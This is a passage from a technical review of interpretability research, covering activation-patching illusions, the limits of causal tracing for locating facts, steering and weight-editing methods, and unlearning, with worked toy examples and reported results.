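Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen. Suppose a component has two hidden values, and later layers read only the second. The values are $(1,0)$ on the donor prompt and $(-1,0)$ on the recipient prompt, so the prompts differ only in the value that later layers don't read. Patching the whole vector turns $(-1,0)$ into $(1,0)$ and leaves the output unchanged, as does patching either value alone.

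Now patch along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The donor's projection is $1/\sqrt2$ and the recipient's is $-1/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,v$:

$$(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)=(0,1).$$

The second value is now 1, and the output changes. The prompts differed only in the first value, but the patch spread that difference over both because $v$ mixes them. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected, the second dormant, and the result an interpretability illusion.

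MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so its nullspace, the set of directions that have no effect on the MLP's output, has at least 2,304 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the IOI task. The S-Inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small, write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers read it. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching produces the desired answers, on the MLP's hidden values and on the residual stream after layer 8. They then tested both directions on sentences with new names and wording.

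| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

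A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both tests, with its disconnected part defined as the part that the name movers' query matrices ignore. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

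The MLP might instead contain two real signals about the names that cancel in ordinary runs, and the patch might disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream, whether or not that MLP contributes to the task.

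### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the effects reflect how networks distribute information. Ordinary activations can vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that the model uses may also have a disconnected part.

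Their example is a network from the original paper with hidden values $(x,0,x)$ and output $2h_2+h_3$, which returns its input $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat $h_3$ as the real route. Wu and colleagues split its direction, $(0,0,1)$, into a part that doesn't affect the output, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and the remainder, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. When the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, patching along the full direction gives 5. Patching with the remainder gives only 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so the route that everyone accepts seems to fail the test.

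That result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. If one rescales it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patch gives the full 5. Rescaling therefore reduces the discrepancy, although the reply says it would increase it. But the rescaled test also accepts $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory. Only one direction affects this network's output, and the remainder of either vector points along it, so the example is too small for the test to tell the two vectors apart. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction take the role of the real one.

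Wu and colleagues make two further criticisms that concern the experiments:

- The reduction in logit difference can be large when few answers change. If an intervention lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50 per cent although the answer is the same. In the IOI experiment the starting difference averaged 3.5, so a cut of 46.7 per cent would lower the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues consider this substantial for one component, since three such components together would switch the answer.
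- In a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need only mean "return the donor's answer", and that it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The second criticism weakens the evidence from factual recall but not from IOI, where the tests used new sentences. Wu and colleagues got almost the same numbers in their own IOI experiment. Intervening in the residual stream switched about 70 per cent of answers, and intervening in the MLP switched 4 per cent. They interpret the 4 per cent as a failure to find anything relevant in the MLP, so both groups think this MLP carries little of the name signal.

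Wu and colleagues would regard a larger effect of this kind as interesting causal structure that the network contains but doesn't normally use. But Makelov and colleagues would call it a wrong explanation of the model's behaviour, because they treat heads and MLPs as meaningful units and patching the whole MLP does nothing. That null result is strong evidence about what the model computes on ordinary inputs, and it doesn't depend on how one splits the direction.

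### Activations outside the model's usual range

The patched vector $(0,1)$ in the first example resembles neither of the activations it came from. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that this is common in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the ordinary activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that, in real models, adding a difference of means, replacing activations with reconstructions from a learned dictionary, and patching with DAS all moved activations measurably away from their usual distribution.

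The shift in activations is often harmless. If the unusual part of an activation doesn't affect later layers, it can't explain a change in the output. But the shift can activate a unit that is inactive on every ordinary input. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a circuit classifies inputs as A or B, and one of its units computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$.

| Activation | Value | Output of the unit |
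|---|---|---|
| Class A, two cases | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 and 0 |
| Class B, two cases | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 and 0 |
| First class B case plus the difference of means | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 |

The difference of means is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$. Adding it to the first class B case makes the circuit answer A, as intended, but only because of this unit, which is off for every natural example of class A.

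One remedy is to move the altered activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. Here that gives $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, which is exactly halfway between the two class A activations, but the circuit no longer outputs A. A method that relies on averages can therefore produce activations outside the model's usual range even when every activation in the average is natural.

The unusual activation can also have effects that a test misses. In an extended version of the circuit, a third answer, C, depends on a signal from the context. A signal of 0.9 is normally too weak to produce C, but it is strong enough after the intervention. Tests with a weaker signal would have shown only the expected change from B to A.

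Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by training DAS with a penalty for moving away from natural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful. They stress that the penalty lowers the risk of activating an unused pathway but does not remove it.

### Changing a state or pushing towards an answer

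In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) report one case that passes much stricter tests and two that do not. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Each of the eight states has a visible part, with four possible values, and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. They used two sets of rules, named after the mathematical groups $Q_8$ and $D_8$.

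At the token that gives the current hidden bit, they edited the residual stream in layer 12. From average activations they had identified a 16-dimensional subspace $U$, the register, that separates the bit's two values. To switch from state $s$ to the state $\tilde s$ with the opposite bit, they applied

$$h\;\to\;h+P_U\big(\mu(\tilde s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for a state. The written text stayed the same. If the model uses the register as its record of the state, it should apply the next move to $\tilde s$.

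It did so in 80 per cent of cases under $Q_8$ and 91 per cent under $D_8$, counting only cases where the two states lead to different next bits. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or outside the register, gave about 2 per cent. Two more tests checked whether the edit merely pushed the model towards a particular answer:

- With the edited state held fixed, they changed the next move. The model's prediction matched the result of the actual move more often than the result of the alternative, by 57 percentage points under $Q_8$ and 68 under $D_8$.
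- They inserted an activation from a real occurrence of the edited state, chosen so that the next bit there differed from the one the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80 and 90 per cent of cases, and repeated the other text's continuation in the rest.

The main result also held in a Mistral model, with agreement of 93 and 94 per cent. Neither the original pretrained model nor a model trained only on final answers used the register. The experiment therefore shows that training on written intermediate states can create a variable that the model reads and updates, but not that ordinary models contain such registers for other tasks.

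Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, a steering method that Todd and colleagues introduced. To build one, researchers give the model prompts with several examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations. They find the attention heads whose outputs best restore performance when inserted into a prompt with shuffled answers. They then average those outputs over many correct prompts and add the result to the residual stream. In the $Q_8$ model, a vector built in a similar way produced the desired next state in 64 per cent of new cases. Only 6 to 13 per cent of its squared length lay inside the register, so it reached a similar result through a very different edit.

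Ordinary language tasks have no known register to compare with, so Shih and colleagues instead asked whether function vectors recreate the activation the model has when it sees correct examples. They chose one setting for each of two models because steering worked well there, and started every run from a prompt with shuffled answers. The reference intervention replaced the final token's activation with the one from the prompt with correct examples, at the chosen layer and every later one. The other effects in the table are fractions of the gain from this reference.

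| Intervention at the final token | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at the strength chosen for steering | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, lengthened to match the function vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
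| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The effective function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Llama the direction still mattered, because no other vector of that length had much of the desired effect. In Qwen a function vector for a different task worked at least as well as the one for the intended task.

Two follow-up experiments are evidence against simple accounts of what the vectors do. In the first, Shih and colleagues subtracted the vector again some layers later, which removed its task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. The layers in between had therefore not turned the vector into a lasting record of the task. In the second, the prompt reassigned the answer labels. The models used the new assignment when they were not steered, but the effect of steering did not change to match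 it.

The failure of the one-layer patch is weaker evidence than it may appear from the table. The earlier tokens still contained the shuffled examples, and later layers could read them through attention. The heads that supplied the function vectors are also in later layers than those where the vectors were added, so the natural activation at that point could not yet contain their output. If the model works out the task later, the natural change there should be small. The results do rule out the explanation that these vectors succeed by restoring the activation the model would normally have at that site. Shih and colleagues accept that the model may represent the task at other positions, in later layers, or across several activations at once.

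### Self-repair and counterweights

Patching can make an irrelevant direction look important, and ablation can hide a component's importance when other components compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that when one attention layer was removed, another increased its effect and made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports such self-repair across ordinary pretraining text, even after the removal of a single head, although the compensation was incomplete and noisy.

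Later components can compensate for an ablation without any mechanism for detecting damage. In the toy model, changing component B's output vector from $(1,0)$ to $(-0.5,0)$ makes B subtract half of what it reads. On the first prompt, the stream after A is $(3,3)$, so B subtracts 1.5 and the output is 1.5. Zero-ablating A leaves a stream of $(2,1)$, so B subtracts 0.5 and the output is again 1.5. The unchanged output suggests that A has no influence, although A adds 1 to the output directly. B follows the same rule in both runs, but ablating A reduces the amount B subtracts by 1, which offsets the loss of A's direct contribution.

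Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like self-repair works this way. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. They moved the core's activation in steps from its ordinary value ($\lambda=1$) to its value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict ($\lambda=-1$), and measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the verdict. The contribution followed a nearly straight line,

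$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda .$$

A negative $\gamma$ marks a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal in the ordinary model and weakens as that signal weakens. Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two new values with a median error of 9 per cent of each direction's range. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

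Ordinary ablation sets $\lambda$ to a value the researcher didn't choose. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement moves it past the partner's value, to $\lambda=-2$. Setting it to zero on the false statement moves it further from the true statement's value, to $\lambda=2$, which strengthens the signal the researcher wanted to remove. Replacing the neuron's value with the dataset mean removes the signal on average, but not for each pair of statements.

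The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues tested only directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The linear relationship holds only between the two natural values. Other cases of self-repair may have other causes, but the result is a reason to measure how later components respond to several settings of the ablated activation before concluding that they switched on to replace it.

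### Do weight edits avoid these problems?

A weight edit, like a patch, can work through a pathway that the original model doesn't use. In the first example, later layers read the hidden values through the matrix $(0,1)$. To make the recipient's activation, $(-1,0)$, produce an output of 1, the ROME formula with $C=I$ gives $\Delta W=(-1,0)$. The edited matrix, $(-1,1)$, also reads the first hidden value, which had no effect on the original model's output. The edit's success therefore doesn't show how the model produced its old answer.

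Makelov and colleagues show that every patch along one direction of an MLP's hidden values has a rank-one weight edit with the same effect at the patched token. Conversely, they found that ROME's edits to layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL closely resembled interventions along single directions. Removing the disconnected part of those directions made the interventions stop working. A successful ROME edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't count this against ROME as an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

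Zero-ablating a head in the weights doesn't help either. Later layers receive the same activations as they would if a hook zeroed the head's output, so the compensating components respond in the same way.

Reading the weights without changing them can provide separate evidence. Ahmad and colleagues measured the alignment between the core's write direction and the input weights of each later component. This alignment predicted which components had the steepest slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models, but not whether a component would oppose or support the core.

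### Tests that strengthen a causal claim

If editing an activation changes the output, later layers respond to that activation. Shih and colleagues claim that the activation holds a particular variable only if later operations also treat the edited value as that variable. The following checks address ways such a claim can be wrong.

| Possible error | Check | Result that counts against the claim |
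|---|---|---|
| The direction depends on variation that later layers ignore | Remove its disconnected part, and separately patch the whole component | The effect largely disappears |
| The search would find a working direction anywhere | Use new examples, and repeat the search with random weights in the component | The direction fails on new examples, or random weights do as well |
| The intervention is far larger than any natural change | Shorten it to the natural size | The effect disappears |
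| Any strong push would do | Add other vectors of the same length | They work equally well |
| The edit supplies an answer rather than a state | Change the operation that comes next | The answer stays the same |
| The edit works through units that are normally off | Compare which units are active in natural and altered runs | Units that are otherwise silent produce the effect |
| Other components hide the effect of an ablation | Try several values between two natural ones, and measure later components each time | Later components offset the change |

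Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which every earlier contribution at a given position has to pass through. They also recommend checking which components write to and read from each direction. Grant and colleagues add that researchers should report how far an intervention moves activations from their usual range and repeat the intervention in varied contexts, since nobody can test every context in which an unusual activation might have a different effect.

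## Does finding where a behaviour sits tell us where to edit?

For facts, the main experiments contradict the assumption that the best place to change a behaviour is the place it comes from. Under this assumption, if a patching experiment shows that layer 6 matters for a model's answer about the Space Needle, then changing that answer means editing the weights of layer 6. Meng and colleagues chose the layers for ROME and MEMIT on this basis. Other researchers argue in the opposite direction and treat a successful edit at a site as confirmation that the site was responsible. For behaviours such as refusal, activation evidence does help researchers choose where to intervene, though not in every case.

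### Causal tracing

The original argument rests on causal tracing, the kind of patching that corrupts a prompt with random noise. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the MLP outputs. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
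3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved outputs at one token position in a few neighbouring layers. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns. It is the normalized patching score from earlier, computed with probabilities instead of logit differences.

These effects are largest on average in early and middle MLP layers, so ROME by default edits layer 6 of GPT-J and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9, counting from 1 (3 to 8 in MEMIT's own numbering, which starts at zero). But when Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts separately, many had their strongest effects in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing showed where to edit, editing layer 6 should work less well for those facts.

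### Testing the inference one fact at a time

Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers of GPT-J, which has 28. They took the facts from CounterFact and kept only those that the model already completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer})-p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})},$$

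which is 1 if the edited model is certain of the new answer.

At layer 6, ROME worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. The two together explained 94.8 per cent, so once the layer is known, the tracing result for a fact adds almost nothing to a prediction of its rewrite score.

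This is a difficult test for tracing because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. The failure at the last layer probably has nothing to do with where the fact is stored. ROME designs its edit for the last token of the subject, and the final MLP's output at that token can't reach the later position where the model predicts the answer.

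The other editing methods left more room for tracing to prove useful. Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move, one for a single layer and one for five adjacent layers. They also varied the goal of the edit, in case tracing is informative about some other kind of change. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the five goals were:

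| Editing problem | Input | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | the ordinary prompt | make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | the ordinary prompt | produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | the ordinary prompt | make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | the ordinary prompt | make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | the prompt with a noisy subject | make "Spain" more probable |

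Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent. The tracing effect explained the most in fact forcing with fine-tuning. Fact forcing has the same input and target as causal tracing but no practical use. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

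Hase and colleagues got similar results with different window sizes, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead. These checks matter because Zhang and Nanda found that the peaks in causal tracing depend on the noise and on the number of layers restored together, so the method itself could have produced the mismatch. The results also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. All this evidence concerns short English statements in models of at most 6 billion parameters, and Hase and colleagues warn against extending it to other kinds of knowledge, larger models or other methods.

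Causal tracing still has some use despite their result. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it computes its edit there than at other tokens. The choice of layer also mattered a great deal, but someone editing a model learns more about which layer to choose by trying edits at several layers than by tracing the fact in question.

### Why the two questions have different answers

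Causal tracing is used to find which activations carry the information that produces the model's present answer. An editor needs to know which weights, if changed, would produce a different answer with few side effects. That depends on anything a component could write after an edit, including outputs it has never written, whereas tracing covers only the values the component takes on real prompts.

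An extreme case in the toy model separates the two. Insert a third component, N, between A and B, and let its matrix be zero. N writes $(0,0)$ on every prompt, so restoring its output never recovers anything, and tracing correctly shows that N plays no part. But N still receives an input, which is $(3,3)$ on the first prompt. To lower the output from 6 to 4, N has to write $(0,-2)$. The rank-one formula, with the identity matrix for the old keys, gives

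$$\Delta W_N=\frac{1}{18}\begin{pmatrix}0\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-\tfrac13&-\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stream then becomes $(3,1)$, B adds 1, and the output is 4. The edit succeeds even though the edited component stored nothing. It also lowers the output on the second prompt from 2 to about 1.3, so we still need to test for side effects.

Hase and colleagues suggest something similar for real models. A transformer builds up information about a fact over many layers, and an edit to one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. If so, many layers could store a given fact, and training happened to use some of them. They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

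If edits work at almost every layer, then success at the layer that tracing picked out doesn't distinguish it from the rest.

### From a patch to a rank-one edit

Makelov and colleagues use the correspondence between patches and rank-one edits, mentioned in the previous section, to explain why edits succeed in so many layers. If a patch can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, the matching edit can too.

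Let $h$ be the MLP's hidden values at the patched token, $W$ its output matrix and $v$ the direction of the patch. The patch adds $c\,v$ to $h$, where $c$ is the donor's projection minus the recipient's, so the MLP's output changes by $c\,Wv$. A rank-one edit $u\,k^\top$ changes the output by $u\,(k\cdot h)$. The two are equal if

$$u=c\,Wv\qquad\text{and}\qquad k\cdot h=1 .$$

Many vectors $k$ satisfy the second condition. ROME uses the one that changes the outputs for old keys least, $k=C^{-1}h/(h^\top C^{-1}h)$. So if a patch along $v$ makes the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris", there is also a ROME-style edit that makes the same change to the MLP's output at that token.

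The edit also applies to every other token, which could spoil the result. Makelov and colleagues replaced their patches with the matching edits and found negligible differences in the model's predictions.

Such patches are also easy to find. An MLP's output matrix has full rank, so for any vector, some combination of hidden values writes it to the residual stream. Mixing that combination with an ignored direction along which the prompts differ gives a working patch, as in the previous section, and hence a working edit. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect rank-one edits to succeed in many MLP layers, whether or not those layers recall the fact.

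To imitate ROME's edits, they used the intervention $h\to h-(v\cdot h)\,v$, where $v$ can have any length. This is exactly equivalent to the rank-one edit $W\to W-Wvv^\top$. The imitation was close in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, which come after the peak around layer 16 that noise-based tracing gives for this model. The explanation is therefore best supported in layers where the fact is supposedly absent, and it hasn't been shown to hold for ROME at the peak. It also covers only rank-one edits, but Hase and colleagues found that tracing was just as uninformative about fine-tuning.

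### Choosing attention heads for steering

Localization does better in the steering experiments of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, who rank attention heads using a patching-based method they call generative causal mediation. The table gives success rates averaged over three models, three tasks (refusal, sycophancy and verse), three steering methods and 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads.

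| How the heads were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| Patching each head | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of the same effect | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Setting each head to zero | 0.26 |

Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score all heads, and on average it does as well as full activation patching. But ranking heads by ablation was no better than choosing them at random. An experiment can therefore show that the model needs a head without showing that the head is a good place to edit.

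The benefit depended on the steering method. For each method, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made 18 comparisons of their three rankings with probes and random choice. With difference-of-means vectors, at least one of the three rankings was significantly better in 94 per cent of comparisons. This fell to 78 per cent with a method that overwrites head outputs with their average, and to 44 per cent with ReFT, which trains its intervention on examples of the desired response. These figures are somewhat biased towards localization, because each comparison is between the best of three rankings and a single alternative.

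Some behaviours hardly needed localization. Steering a random 3 per cent of heads made the models less sycophantic on every prompt in the main dataset. In some cases, steering all heads worked as well as steering a selected few. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect selection to matter more when controlling several concepts together or a concept that the model represents weakly, but they did not test this.

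### Turning a steering vector into a map for weight edits

In these experiments, researchers chose where to change activations. Sun and colleagues use activation evidence to choose weight edits, which is closer to the inference that failed for facts. Their method, Steer2Edit, first takes the mean output of an attention block or MLP on responses that show a behaviour and subtracts its mean output on responses that don't. This gives a vector $v$, and $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. The method then builds an edit $\Delta W=\lambda\,u\,k^\top$ for each attention head and MLP neuron in three steps.

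1. **What to write.** The edit should change the component's output only along $v$, which forces $u=\hat v$.
2. **When to write it.** For an input $h$, the component already contributes $v\cdot Wh=(W^\top v)\cdot h$ along the steering direction. The edit should be large on the inputs where this contribution is large, so $k$ points along $W^\top v$.
3. **How strongly.** Let $\mu$ be the component's average input and $g=\cos(v,W\mu)$, which is positive if the component usually pushes towards the behaviour and negative if it pushes against it. The method maximizes the total of $g\lambda$ over all components, minus penalties on the size and number of edits. The solution is

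$$\lambda=\operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g|-\rho\alpha,\,0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\rho$ limits the total amount of editing and $\alpha$ sets how few components share it.

For instance, with $\rho=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.4$, a component with $g=0.5$ gets $\lambda=1$, one with $g=-0.3$ gets $\lambda\approx-0.33$, and one with $g=0.1$ gets no edit.

Substituting the first two results into the edit gives

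$$W+\Delta W=\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{\|W^\top\hat v\|}\,\hat v\hat v^\top\Big)W .$$

The edit thus rescales what the component already writes along $v$. In the toy model, with $v=(0,1)$ and $\lambda=1$ for component A, the lower left entry of A's matrix rises from 1 to 2, and the outputs on the two prompts are 8 and 2. Adding the steering vector $(0,2)$ after A gave 8 and 4. The second outputs differ because A writes nothing along $v$ on that prompt, so the edit has no effect there, while the steering vector is added whatever A writes.

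Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three kinds of activation steering, on two models for each behaviour. When performance on unrelated tasks was matched, Steer2Edit outperformed the strongest of the three by 17.2 per cent at refusing harmful requests disguised by jailbreak attacks and by 9.8 per cent at preferring true answers to false ones. It also shortened the models' written reasoning by 12.2 per cent more.

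The best settings for refusal and truthfulness changed a small number of attention heads, while those for reasoning length changed many MLP neurons across many layers. This fits the finding that the two single-layer steering methods barely shortened the reasoning. When Sun and colleagues varied the editing budgets for heads and neurons separately, truthfulness depended mainly on the budget for heads and reasoning length on the budget for neurons.

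Still, the headline gains come from comparing complete methods. Steer2Edit differs from the other methods in which components it changes, how its effect varies with the input, and how it spreads the change over the network, so the gains can't be attributed to the choice of components alone. A closer parallel to the test on facts would be to apply edits of the same form and total size to randomly chosen components.

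### Do facts and behaviours differ?

The difference between facts and behaviours may come partly from the methods used. ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning all use gradient descent to find whatever change produces the new answer at the layer they are given, so they can create a signal where there was none. Difference-of-means steering and Steer2Edit reuse signals that the model already produces, so they need components that carry those signals. ReFT also steers behaviours, but it trains its intervention, and localization helped it much less.

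On this reading, knowing where a behaviour sits is most useful when an intervention amplifies or reduces something the model already does, and less useful when optimization can build a new route. The evidence doesn't settle this, because Hase and colleagues tested only optimized weight edits on facts, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested only activation interventions on behaviours.

### Removing knowledge

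Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, such as private details a model memorized during training, without replacing it with a new answer. Localization might matter more here, because an edit that only overrides a memory leaves it in the weights.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, examined methods that restrict unlearning to selected parameters. In controlled experiments, they found no fixed set of parameters that had to change. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, updating randomly selected regions worked equally well. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue instead that identifying the components behind a specific mechanism can make editing and unlearning more precise and robust.

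This dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given memory. Comparing localization methods with each other shows only whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the locations in advance. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with invented personal profiles. They divided the profiles into six groups and let each group update only its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then tested whether unlearning methods could remove the details of three groups while keeping those of the other three.

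Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by how well its weight changes distinguished the right weights from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, but it suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that was told which weights to change and scored 0.915. As with facts, a method could change the model's answers without finding where the information was.

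The difference appeared when they tried to recover the removed information. They briefly fine-tuned the unlearned models on other personal data and asked about each of the 100 removed profiles up to 200 times. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, two methods that first select parts of the model to edit, leaked a large share of the email addresses. SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. But SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, so accurate targeting was not always necessary.

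The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. But Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found a similar pattern in two open models without this preparation. They identified weight vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use, whereas directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made adversarial prompts less effective at recovering it.

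Hase and colleagues' fact-erasure test doesn't contradict these results, because it measured only how far the probability of the old answer fell. Tracing can fail to predict that fall even if true erasure depends on reaching the right weights. The best weights to update may also change during unlearning. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) keeps the unlearning objective fixed and studies which parameters to update and whether to change that choice later.

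Boglioni and colleagues concede that ordinary models may not store memories locally enough for any method to find them. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorizes to chosen parameters during training, so that its location is known before anyone needs to remove it.

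## Which kind of intervention changes behaviour better?

If edits succeed in many parts of a model, the choice between editing weights and editing activations depends on which changes behaviour more reliably and with less damage. Published comparisons give conflicting results, and most test complete methods, which differ in training data, number of parameters and strength as well as in where they act. In several comparisons, a well-chosen prompt does better than most interventions of either kind.

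### What a fair comparison measures

Comparing interventions requires measuring how far the target behaviour changes, how well the change carries over to new kinds of input (such as prompts in another language), and how much the model loses in fluency, knowledge and other abilities. All three depend on the intervention's strength. A strong steering vector can change the target behaviour more than a low-rank adapter does but also reduce fluency more, and halving the vector's length can reverse both results. Researchers therefore need to vary the strength of each method and compare how far the target behaviour changes when the loss of other abilities is equal.

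The strengths of different interventions are hard to match, because doubling a steering vector and doubling an adapter are unrelated changes. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) put different methods on one scale by measuring how far each moves an activation relative to its original size, $\|x'-x\|/\|x\|$. They tested only activation methods and prompting, but the same scale would work for weight edits, which also change activations. For ten simple topics, such as coffee and chess, asking for the topic in the prompt gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the activation methods.

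### Subtracting two opposed fine-tunes

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, report that editing weights often generalizes further than steering activations. Their method, contrastive weight steering, fine-tunes the same model twice, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite. To control sycophancy, for example, one set of training answers could flatter the user and the other could be frank. The difference between the two task vectors gives a direction:

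$$w=(\theta_+-\theta_0)-(\theta_--\theta_0)=\theta_+-\theta_-,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+\lambda w .$$

Here $\theta_0$ lists the original weights, $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ list the weights after each fine-tune, and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

The second fine-tune matters because training on flattering answers also teaches the model their length, format and subject matter. If the frank answers share these features, both fine-tunes teach them, and the subtraction removes much of what the two fine-tunes share. Subtracting two averages does the same for a steering vector.

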